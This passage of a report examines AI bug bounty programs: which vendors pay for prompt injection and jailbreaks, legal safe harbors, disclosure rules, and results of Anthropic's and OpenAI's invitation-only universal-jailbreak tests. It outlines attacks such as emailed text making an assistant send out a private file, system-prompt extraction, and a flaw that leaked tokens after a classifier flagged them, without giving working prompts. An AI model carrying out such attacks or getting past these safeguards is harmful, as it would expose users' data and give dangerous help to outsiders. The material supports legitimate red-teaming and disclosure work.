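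These arguments are convincing for most jailbreaks. Rude language does little damage, and an answer anyone could find with a search engine adds little to what a malicious person can already do. OpenAI excludes both. Google's March 2025 rules excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools, and Microsoft's content category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm covers only information that is not readily available to the public.

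The argument that a fault affects only the user's own session fails when the forbidden answer would help someone build a biological weapon. The user is then the potential attacker, and the victims may never have used the product.

The arguments about duplicates and infinite supply are also weaker for a universal jailbreak, which has to work on a whole list of forbidden questions. Far fewer methods will pass this test than will produce one bad answer, and staff can compare the ones that pass to spot duplicates. The supply may still be unlimited in principle, but a vendor can tolerate that if an expert needs several weeks to find each one.

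A universal jailbreak may have no single fix, but the vendor learns from it even before attempting a repair. The aims Anthropic lists for its model-safety bounty include continuously assessing its safeguards and testing whether its monitoring can detect attacks. If someone finds a universal jailbreak on the first afternoon, the company has strong evidence that its safeguards don't work, and it may want to delay a release. Months of failed attempts by skilled people also give it some evidence about the safeguards, but this evidence that they work is much weaker.

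Another argument for paying for jailbreaks is that people will look for them anyway. Google acknowledged that researchers were doing a great deal of work on jailbreaks while they were out of scope, and that the community kept asking Google to include them. Someone who finds a jailbreak and has nowhere to sell it can post it on social media, where they may gain followers and people with worse intentions can copy it. Anthropic says it wants to encourage people to report publicly available jailbreaks through one legitimate channel.

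Bounties plausibly discourage people from posting jailbreaks online, but the effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write. This reason for paying also applies mainly to dangerous jailbreaks. If a method for producing rude limericks spreads online, the vendor suffers some embarrassment, and paying for every such method would be an expensive way to prevent it.

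Payment could also draw new people into searching for ways to obtain weapons information, which is a reason to admit researchers selectively, as OpenAI does. Its public safety program excludes jailbreaks, but it has turned an earlier campaign into an ongoing private program for universal jailbreaks of its biological safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). Google has been more cautious. In its late-2024 review, it planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to judge their impact and recognise duplicates, but it excluded jailbreaks from the program it opened a year later.

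The disagreement is therefore narrower than it appears from the public rules. A company that adds someone else's model to its website generally has no safeguard of its own against biological weapons, so it can reasonably leave jailbreaks out of its bounty. A laboratory that builds a model capable of giving dangerous help, and relies on safeguards to prevent it, should pay for universal jailbreaks of those safeguards. It needs to know how hard they are to defeat, and the harm would fall on people outside the laboratory.

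### Six reports under five sets of rules

Six invented reports show where the rules differ. In each one, the researcher is the first to report the fault, and the fault affects a current product.

1. A user persuades an assistant to insult him.
2. A user gets an assistant to print its system prompt, which contains no passwords or personal data.
3. A stranger sends an email whose text makes the recipient's assistant send a private file to the stranger, without asking the recipient.
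4. A customer asks an assistant for a document and receives one belonging to another customer, because the server did not check permissions.
5. An assistant gives the wrong date for a battle.
6. One method gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions about biological weapons, with information that is not readily available.

The table shows whether each report would probably qualify for a reward.

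| Report | Google | OpenAI | GitHub Copilot | Microsoft Copilot | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude output | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Leaked system prompt | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not | No | Rules conflict |
| Emailed text sends out a file | Yes | Yes, safety program | Yes, in an equivalent form | Yes | Yes |
| Cross-customer data access | Yes | Yes, security program | Yes | Yes | Only through prompt injection |
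| Wrong answer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Universal jailbreak on biological weapons | No | Private program only | No | Not under this bounty | Yes, with a second category |

Only the email attack qualifies in every program, with conditions. OpenAI requires the attack to work at least half the time. An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot belongs in that product's own bounty program. For GitHub Copilot, a coding tool, the equivalent would be text in an issue that makes the coding agent send a file to an address outside its environment. 0DIN requires the assistant to be one of the agent products it covers.

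Cross-customer access through an assistant is a conventional security fault. The four vendors would pay for it because they own the server and can add the missing check. 0DIN requires application faults to begin with a prompt injection, and the customer in this case only asked for a document, so the researcher should report it to the vendor.

The outcome is least certain for a leaked system prompt. OpenAI's safety program covers exposed proprietary information, which might include a system prompt. GitHub closes reports about reading model names, versions or policy metadata because they don't involve access to other customers' data, and the same reasoning would apply to a leaked prompt. 0DIN's pages are inconsistent. Its *AI Bug Bounty* page lists system prompt extraction as an example of a medium-severity fault, its terms set low as the minimum severity for prompt extraction, and its scope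 page marks it as not applicable for every model listed. A researcher would do well to send the abstract first.

The programs would also treat a universal jailbreak differently. GitHub would reject it under its rule against conversations unrelated to programming. Microsoft would want it as a content report but would not pay for it through the Copilot bounty. 0DIN might reject a method that worked only for biological weapons, however well it worked, because the researcher has to show success in a second category. OpenAI would pay for the same method if it had accepted the researcher into its private program.

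Whether a wrong answer qualifies can depend on what caused it. A report that an assistant gave the wrong date for a battle earns nothing by itself. It might qualify if an attacker could cause the error by planting a lasting false instruction in another user's assistant that changed its later answers. Google has a category for lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, and the report could fall under it even if the wrong date were the only visible symptom.

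## What researchers may test and what they may publish

To show that an email can make an assistant send out a private file, a researcher has to attack the assistant. The vendor's ordinary terms of service probably forbid this, and it may be a crime under computer-misuse law. She therefore needs the vendor's permission, and if the assistant uses another company's tools, she may need that company's permission too.

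### Where permission comes from

Researchers usually get most of their permission to test from the bounty program's rules, and GitHub is unusually clear about the legal effect of its own. GitHub treats research that follows its bounty rules as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against breaking into computers. It also waives any claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for bypassing technical protections on the applications in scope. If a researcher breaks the rules by accident or in good faith, GitHub promises not to take legal action or notify the police.

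A vendor that has promised not to sue can still close a researcher's account for breaking its terms of service, and without an account she can't retest the fault. GitHub waives the restrictions in its site policies that conflict with permitted research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, some companies do suspend researchers who report flaws.

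No vendor can give permission on behalf of another company. GitHub warns researchers that it cannot bind third parties, who may still sue or call the police. Agents make this problem more common because they connect to many outside services. OpenAI requires anyone testing the risks of MCP connections to comply with third parties' terms of service.

Suppose a researcher connects an agent to a project-tracking service, plants an instruction in a ticket in her own workspace, and asks the agent to summarise the ticket. Her target is the agent, but the hostile text is on the tracking company's server, and that company's terms may forbid it. She could ask the company for permission first, or connect the agent to a test server she runs herself.

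In 2022 the US Department of Justice also gave researchers some protection by announcing that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, has no force in other countries, and may not cover AI research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance on this.

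### Why a software safe harbor may not cover harmful output

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for customers and researchers, defines good-faith security research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. This clearly covers looking for a missing permission check, but it may not cover testing whether a hiring assistant favors men, because a secure system can still produce biased rankings. Rob Enderle, an analyst quoted in MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, similarly says that bias and methods of bypassing safety features often don't fit frameworks built for software bugs.

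Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises no legal action over research that follows the policy, but it excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of models. It also invites people to report jailbreaks by email, though the safe harbor doesn't clearly cover the testing needed to find them. The company's public bounty rules of May 2026 contain the same exclusion and a similar invitation. Anthropic is unlikely to sue someone for sending a report it asked for, but a cautious researcher would want written assurance.

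The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* found the same gap in an earlier comparison of other companies' policies. Legal protections at companies such as Meta covered only traditional security issues. Cohere, another model developer, allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor, which shows that a vendor can close much of the gap with a few words. Many vendors' policies don't mention AI at all, so researchers have to guess whether their work is covered.

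### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that its customers can adopt. It can stand alone or accompany the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, HackerOne's 2022 statement for ordinary software. An organization that adopts the AI version promises to:

- recognise good-faith AI research as authorized and refrain from legal action over it
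- grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would restrict the research
- support researchers if third parties pursue claims over authorized research.

HackerOne lists unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness problems among the things researchers may probe under this safe harbor. It would probably cover the person testing the hiring assistant.

The promise applies only to AI systems that the organization owns or controls. A shop that builds an assistant on another company's model can authorize attacks on the assistant's instructions, documents and tools, because it controls them, but it doesn't own the model. If a researcher tries to jailbreak the model through the shop's website, it is unclear whose system she is testing, so she should ask before starting.

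The promise of support against third parties may also protect researchers less than it suggests. HackerOne's announcement doesn't specify what an organization must do. GitHub's rules include a similar promise, but GitHub agrees only to make it known that the researcher complied and refuses to defend or indemnify her. Enderle therefore seems too optimistic in expecting the framework to shield security firms from much of their AI liability.

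Adopting the safe harbor doesn't change a program's scope. A vendor could authorize research into harmful output and still decline to pay for the results.

HackerOne also argues that an organization should not decide by itself whether someone acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice among researchers, and the organization may not withdraw protection retroactively. GitHub reserves the sole right to decide whether a violation was in good faith, and Anthropic makes its safe harbor depend on its own "sole determination". HackerOne's rule is better, because a vendor embarrassed by a finding is a poor judge of the researcher's motives. But that rule will be harder to apply to AI safety research, where common practice is less settled than in software security.

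There seems to be no public count of the programs that have adopted the AI safe harbor, though HackerOne could easily produce one because it shows a badge on each adopter's page. The nearest figure is for the software safe harbor, which HackerOne describes as widely adopted. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an automated testing tool, found that 171 of the 590 programs visible to a researcher's account (29%) had adopted it. The audit is weak evidence because it relies on private data and describes a rule change of May 11 despite its date of May 6.

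The number for the AI version is probably lower. HackerOne turns on the software safe harbor by default for new programs, but customers have to choose the AI one, which is also nearly four years newer. Even Anthropic, which HackerOne's announcement names as a customer, may not have adopted it. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's public bounty policy from May 2026, the field for the AI safe harbor is empty. That doesn't prove Anthropic declined, so researchers should check for the badge.

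### Rules to follow while testing

Vendors generally expect researchers to attack only their own accounts. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that any victim account in OpenAI's safety program must be a test account the researcher owns, and that testing must not endanger real accounts. Anthropic's public bounty requires researchers to register test accounts with their HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to their web requests, which helps its staff investigate and confirm reports.

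A researcher testing the email attack would create two accounts and put an invented file in one. If a message from the other account makes the assistant send her that file, she has shown the fault without touching anyone else's data. Anthropic tells researchers to exploit a fault only as far as needed to prove it exists. If a real customer's document appears, she must stop, keep no copy, and mention the access in her report.

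Protecting other people's data can conflict with the need to show that an attack works reliably. OpenAI wants evidence that a hijack makes the agent misbehave at least half the time. Researchers can repeat an attack as often as they like against test files they have made up, but they shouldn't repeat one that exposes other people's data.

Repeating a test many times may require a script, and programs often restrict automation. Anthropic forbids tools that generate substantial traffic. When pwnkit searched the 590 policies for terms about automation, it classed 131 as banning it, 198 as discouraging or limiting it, and 259 as not mentioning it. Only two explicitly allowed it. Keyword searches misread some policies, but researchers clearly shouldn't assume that a program allows automated testing.

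A bounty program cannot waive laws against possessing certain material. Longpre and colleagues warn that even keeping or submitting evidence that a model produced child sexual abuse material may be a crime, and they found that few reporting systems give researchers guidance about it. Researchers should therefore not try to produce such material.

For doubtful cases, GitHub's advice is to ask first. It treats contact before the test as a significant factor when it judges good faith.

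### What researchers may publish

Anthropic says in its public bounty rules that it fully supports researchers' right to disclose faults. But it also asks them not to tell anyone else that a fault exists until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for giving it. A researcher whose report goes unfixed for a year must therefore rely mostly on Anthropic's goodwill for permission to publish.

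Private programs are stricter. Participants in Anthropic's invitation-only model-safety program sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the program exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak, even a resolved one, or details of the test questions, the safeguards or the other participants.

Vendors need some secrecy because repairs take time. The average time to resolve a report at HackerOne fell from 135 days to 62, but the number of valid reports still open more than doubled between 2024 and 2026. The average excludes these open reports, so many researchers will wait much longer than 62 days. The figures cover all reports on the platform, and faults that require retraining a model could take longer to fix.

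Vendors have a stronger argument for withholding details when a jailbreak produces dangerous content. Publishing the details of a missing permission check does little harm once the company has fixed it. But a published method for getting weapons information might work again with slight changes, or work on another company's model, so it is reasonable to withhold the text of such a jailbreak even after the vendor marks it resolved.

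That argument doesn't justify keeping everything secret. A researcher could report that a safeguard failed, roughly how much of the test it failed, and how long the repair took, without helping anyone repeat the attack. This would give the public some independent information about the safeguard.

Critics also object that invited groups are narrow. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects the members of its red-team network and assigns their work, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Stanford HAI argues that a safe harbor would make evaluation larger, more diverse and more independent. This seems right, since a vendor is likely to invite people with a record of finding the faults it already looks for. A nurse, for example, is unlikely to be invited but might notice dangerous medical advice that a professional jailbreaker would miss.

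Secrecy can also prevent other vendors from learning that they share a fault. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Vendors may have commercial reasons to keep reports private, and researchers have to contact the other vendors themselves.

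Anthropic's rules conflict on whether researchers may report faults to other developers. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks researchers to report a fault separately to every AI company it affects, and in its public bounty rules it promises never to restrict reports about similar faults elsewhere. But it forbids participants in its model-safety program to reveal jailbreaks outside the program without consent. On a plain reading, a participant who finds a jailbreak that also works on Google's and OpenAI's models needs Anthropic's consent to warn those companies. Anthropic might readily give it, but a standing exception for confidential reports to other developers would be safer.

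### FLARE-AI and shared reporting

Longpre and colleagues propose a shared form, FLARE-AI, that can send one report to many organizations. They based it on their survey of 12 prominent reporting systems and on talks between June and August 2025 with experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or did not know which one to use. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

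The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the ordinary submission and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, though a researcher can fill in up to 30.

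FLARE-AI then produces a report that both people and software can read. If the report names a model, FLARE-AI suggests sending it to the model's developer and other relevant recipients, such as security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. The researcher can send the report through the form, or download it and contact the recipients directly. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its server.

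The form deals fairly well with the narrowness of invited groups, since anyone can use it, and it removes much of the work of reporting to several vendors. It can't release anyone from a non-disclosure agreement. Sending a report to five companies at once could also break a bounty's rule against telling third parties before the vendor agrees. A researcher who wants a reward should check that rule before choosing recipients. If the report contains a dangerous jailbreak, she should also leave public databases off the list of recipients.

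There is little evidence yet of how well the system works. Security researchers tested early prototypes by reporting real flaws they had already found. They identified problems with the form, such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the developers fixed. People could complete the form in these tests, but the developers have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports, quicker triage or better coordination. Several organizations have committed to connecting their own systems to it, but vendors still have to act on the reports they receive.

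### Finding the owner of a fault

A researcher often finds a fault in an application without knowing which company caused it. Suppose a shop's AI assistant reads a product review containing a hidden instruction and emails a customer's order history to a stranger. More than one company may be at fault. The shop may have given the assistant email access it didn't need, the company that supplied the email connection may have omitted a confirmation step, and the model may be unusually likely to follow instructions in reviews.

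The researcher should normally tell the shop first, because it can switch off the email access that afternoon. The model's maker needs to know if the same weakness appears in other companies' applications, but the researcher can check this only where she has permission to test. The table gives a reasonable reporting order for common cases.

| Finding | Report first to | Then consider telling |
|---|---|---|
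| The application's server skips a permission check | The application's owner | Usually nobody else |
| A connected tool returns data the user may not see | The tool's maker | The application's owner |
| A model obeys planted text in several applications | The owners of the applications | The model's maker |
| A jailbreak works on several companies' models | Each maker, in a separate report | A coordinator such as CERT/CC, if the makers don't reply |

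FLARE-AI can help researchers find where to send a report, but it doesn't determine who has to fix the fault. Longpre and colleagues leave supply-chain faults to future work, including those that spread when one company fine-tunes another's model or relies on it through an API.

GitHub may share the substance of a report with an affected third party, but only after it tells the researcher and the third party commits in writing not to take legal action against her. GitHub also needs her written permission to share her name. This procedure is sensible, and other vendors could adopt it without waiting for a common reporting system.

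Researchers may earn less when the fault they find turns out to be someone else's. Under its public bounty rules, Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for a fault that a third party fixes in coordination with the company. Researchers therefore have a reason to work out who can fix a fault before reporting it, even though the vendor is often better placed to find out.

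## Running an invitation-only test of a model's safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI test for universal jailbreaks by giving invited researchers a fixed list of forbidden questions. Anthropic has run several of these tests on HackerOne since 2024 and has published many of the results. These results show how such a test works and how much a vendor can conclude when no researcher finds a universal jailbreak.

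### Designing the test

The vendor starts by choosing which harm to test for. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios in 2024 that jailbreaks work to some extent on every deployed model, so a contest to extract any forbidden answer would end within hours. For its 2024 test, Anthropic chose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains that a person without scientific training would need detailed help with most of the steps in making such a weapon, and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A single lucky answer would do that person little good, so the test could concentrate on jailbreaks that work reliably.

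The questions should resemble what a malicious person would need to know, but the list must not reveal anything dangerous, because hundreds of people may see it. Anthropic used ten questions in 2024. More than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, and only four contained one to the hardest. If every question had been as easy as the easiest, someone might well have answered all ten.

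A fixed list of questions also becomes less useful as people get to know it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions for later tests and gave participants the previous set, with the marking schemes, for practice.

The definition of "universal" can change the result. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a method that works on the vast majority of questions in a field, but the 2024 test required answers to all ten questions. Nine reports described jailbreaks that got answers to at least seven. If seven had been enough, Anthropic would have announced as many as nine universal jailbreaks instead of none. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added a different condition, that the prompt had to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation, which also tests whether the vendor would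 notice the attack.

Anthropic received 800 applications, used its Claude 3 Opus model to score the written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited the 405 highest scorers. Only 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. A vendor that wants 200 active testers should probably invite more than 400. It also needs enough staff to reply to them, and Anthropic said it started with an invited group partly so that it could give timely feedback.

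Participants need free access to the test system, which can attract people who want a free model. Anthropic at first gave out API credits, then switched to a free model name reserved for testing. Cunningham and colleagues exclude from their count of attempts anyone whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, because that person may not have been testing the safeguards.

The vendor must also decide how much to tell participants. Anthropic described the system's architecture to the 2024 group, told them which of their answers had passed, and usually let them resubmit once. Real attackers don't get this help, so in this respect the test was harder on the safeguards than ordinary use.

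To set a standard for how much information counts as an answer, Anthropic has a model without safeguards answer each question and lists the key points. A second model counts how many of those points appear in a participant's answer. The answer passes if it contains at least half the average number of points in the unguarded answers. If those average 12 points, for example, an answer with six passes.

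Participants in 2024 had to submit each message's identification number so that staff could confirm that the answer came from the test system. The value of this check became clear in June 2026, when a researcher published what looked like jailbroken answers from Claude Fable 5, a newly released Anthropic model. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

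Most of these programs pay for partial success. In 2024, the reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report. But an answer earned full credit if it was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to look for a stronger attack once they reached that threshold. Anthropic later multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each answer that reached 75% of the unguarded model's detail, and moved money from narrow jailbreaks to universal ones.

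Finally, the vendor repairs the safeguards and tests them again. Anthropic's older output classifier evaluated each answer separately from the question, and attackers exploited this. Its replacement evaluates the two together. Anthropic then invited researchers to attack the new version. This was necessary because repeating the old attacks would have shown only that those attacks no longer worked.

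### The 2024 prototype test

The 183 active participants worked on the prototype for about two months. Anthropic usually puts their effort at more than 3,000 hours, a cautious figure. Sharma and colleagues estimate 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs and the hours that 69 participants reported, and they acknowledge that participants may have overstated their hours.

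Anthropic received 113 reports and set aside 28 that were invalid, off-topic or superseded. None of the remaining 85 showed the model answering all ten questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. No report showed fully detailed answers to more than five questions, and the most successful participant got six such answers across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000, about $20 per estimated hour of work, none of it for a universal jailbreak.

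Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and they think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. They also acknowledge that the grader could have missed some harmful answers.

One report did appear at first to answer everything, but it relied on a fault in the surrounding software that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged harmful text. Anthropic excluded the report because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a vendor deciding whether to release a product should count such a report as a successful attack, because someone who wants the forbidden text doesn't care which component failed.

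The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate Sharma and colleagues call impractically high. A filter that refused every request would stop every jailbreak, so a test in which nobody succeeds means little unless the vendor also publishes how often the system refuses harmless requests.

Anthropic then trained better classifiers, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. They raised refusals by an average of only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but refusals rose more on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would meet more of them than most users. The invited researchers had not attacked this improved version, so their thousands of hours of testing provided evidence about an earlier system that Anthropic could not have released.

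### The February 2025 demo

Anthropic then let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers, from February 3 to 10, 2025. The demo had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model and spent roughly 3,700 hours on it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It called another team's method borderline, because the method needed substantial changes for some questions and part of the answer had to go into the last prompt. The other two teams had no universal method, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says they used several separate jailbreaks.

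Anthropic offered no money at the start. On the third day, it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later added $25,000 for the other two teams, bringing the total to $55,000. The prizes may have encouraged people to keep trying, but the successes might have come on the same days without them.

With $20,000 at stake, the rules should settle the borderline case in advance by stating how much participants may change a prompt between questions and still be using one method. A participant who changes only a few words is clearly still using one method, and one who rewrites the whole prompt probably is not.

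The demo also revealed a problem with using a safety-trained model as the grader. Claude refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions at level four. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if it had rerun the grader, and even one wrongly failed answer could have changed the number of winners. Anthropic corrected the errors and regraded two people who had passed level seven but not level eight.

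The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned quickly whether an answer was good enough, whereas a malicious person might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a live product it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and blocked new methods as they appeared. But a real attacker can take much longer than a week.

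### What a null result proves

The prototype test produced a null result: nobody found a universal jailbreak. A simple calculation shows how much this rules out. Suppose that each of the 183 participants had the same chance, p, of finding one, and that they worked independently. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^183. The highest value of p that still gives a 5% chance of this happening is about 1.6%:

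(1 − p)^183 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/183 ≈ 1.6%

The 95% upper bound on the success rate per participant is 1.6%. At that rate, the 339 people in the demo would produce five or six successes, so four winning teams would not contradict the earlier result even if the demo had used the same system. If the true rate were one in 339, matching the demo's single universal jailbreak, a group of 183 would still find none about 58% of the time.

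The comparison is only illustrative because the two tests differed so much. The 2024 test used a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests to be usable, while the demo probably used a less restrictive version. The 2024 test had ten questions covering several kinds of weapon, and the demo had eight about chemical weapons. Selected participants had two months to work on the 2024 test, while the demo was open to anyone for a week.

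Even the participant counts are not quite comparable. Anthropic's chart for the demo shows 339 people passing the first level, the same as its figure for all participants, so that figure may leave out people who tried the first question and failed. The 183 participants in the earlier test were only those who had sent enough queries and received enough refusals to count as active.

The calculation also assumes that participants are interchangeable, but skill at jailbreaking is very uneven. If only one person in 5,000 can defeat a system, a test that doesn't include such a person will find nothing, however many hours the others spend. The demo's universal jailbreak also came from a team of two, so not everyone worked alone.

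A low success rate can still be too high for a popular product. At 1.6%, about 16 of every thousand attackers like those in the test would succeed, and any of them could publish the method for others to copy. The null result shows only that these participants, with the time and money offered, did not defeat this version on these questions.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much the prototype would hinder a real attacker. Because the most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a long process. On that assumption, a person who needs detailed answers at 20 independent steps would get all of them about once in 27,000 attempts. The real protection is probably much weaker, because a method that works at one step is likely to work at similar ones, and someone who fails at a step can try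 again or look elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues present the estimate only as an illustration.

### Later bounties on Claude

In its May 2025 program, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited the earlier participants, took new applications, and ran the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until May 18. On May 22 it moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4, a more capable model.

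Cunningham and colleagues report results from four rounds of bounty testing, grouped by safeguard system instead of by date. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet results probably come from the May program, because it tested the same model. In each round, participants tried to get the model to answer eight CBRN questions, and an answer again had to contain at least half the detail the model would give without safeguards.

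| Safeguard system | Model | Attempts | Reports answering at least six questions | Reports answering all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two such classifiers, a cheap one followed by a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
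| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks in the first row took an average of 27 hours each, by the participants' own estimates. The one in the second row took 100 hours. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. That system refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so it was practical to use, unlike the safeguards behind the 2024 null result.

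The production system's result suggests that the safeguards improved, but the numbers are too small to show by how much, and luck could explain much of the result. In the first round, universal jailbreaks occurred at a rate of four in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time. Anthropic also changed the model, the rewards and half of the questions during the testing.

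The third row shows most clearly that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. Participants made 569,000 attempts on that system without finding one, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't name the experts, though elsewhere they thank the research group FAR.AI and the British and American government AI institutes for testing various versions.

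An invited bounty can miss what such experts find, partly because few people will spend weeks on a problem for an uncertain prize, while a specialist team usually draws a salary whether or not it succeeds. Anthropic's first selection also depended on how well applicants described themselves. Screening for ethics is sensible, but it excludes some of the people most like real attackers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their group represented only some possible adversaries. A laboratory that relies on these safeguards should hire a specialist team as well as running a bounty, and should treat a successful attack by either group as a failure of the system.

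Anthropic's standing program, as the company described it in March 2026, pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that elicits detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Accepted researchers get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with the same classifiers as the live version, and they can report at any time. Ongoing testing suits safeguards that change often, because failing to find a jailbreak last year is weak evidence that this month's classifiers are secure. Anthropic's description does not include results.

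### The Cyber Jailbreak program

Anthropic's newest HackerOne program followed a safeguard failure found outside its bounties. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers to block dangerous help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon got past them and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

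Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor. It found that less capable models, including other companies', could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. It had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the jailbreak bypassed only this margin. If other models give the same help, the jailbreak added little danger, but Anthropic was judging its own product and had strong reasons to want it back on sale.

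To fix the fault, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, so an attacker with a different method might succeed more often. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic says government researchers tested both versions of the safeguards and found them extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

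In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was launching a HackerOne program for possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A later Anthropic post confirms that the program has opened and sets out a draft scale for jailbreak severity. Neither post states a reward or says that researchers need an invitation. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")*, an article on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, calls the program a bug bounty but gives no amounts. Researchers should check the terms on HackerOne before working on it for weeks.

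A cyber program is harder to design than a biological one because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help a programmer fix a known vulnerability, but not to write an exploit for a stranger. The company tries to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities only when other widely available models could not find them. A jailbreak that is serious today may therefore no longer matter next year, if a free model can do the same work by then. Researchers should test the same request on other models before reporting a jailbreak.

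### OpenAI's biology campaigns and Snap's contest

OpenAI's campaigns have a similar goal to Anthropic's, but OpenAI has said much less about how they ended. After its 2025 challenge on the ChatGPT agent, it ran one on GPT-5, with testing starting on September 16, 2025. It invited biology testers from a list it had vetted and took applications from people with experience in AI testing, security, or chemical and biological risk. It offered $25,000 for the first true universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered using several prompts.

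The next campaign opened for applications on April 23, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five biology questions and limited the test to GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The top prize remained $25,000 and was again reserved for the first universal jailbreak.

A prize for the first success limits the vendor's costs but weakens the test. Participants who think someone else is ahead have less reason to continue, and after a win the vendor may never hear about other methods. Anthropic's standing program pays for each new universal jailbreak, which is better if the vendor wants to know how many ways its safeguards can be bypassed.

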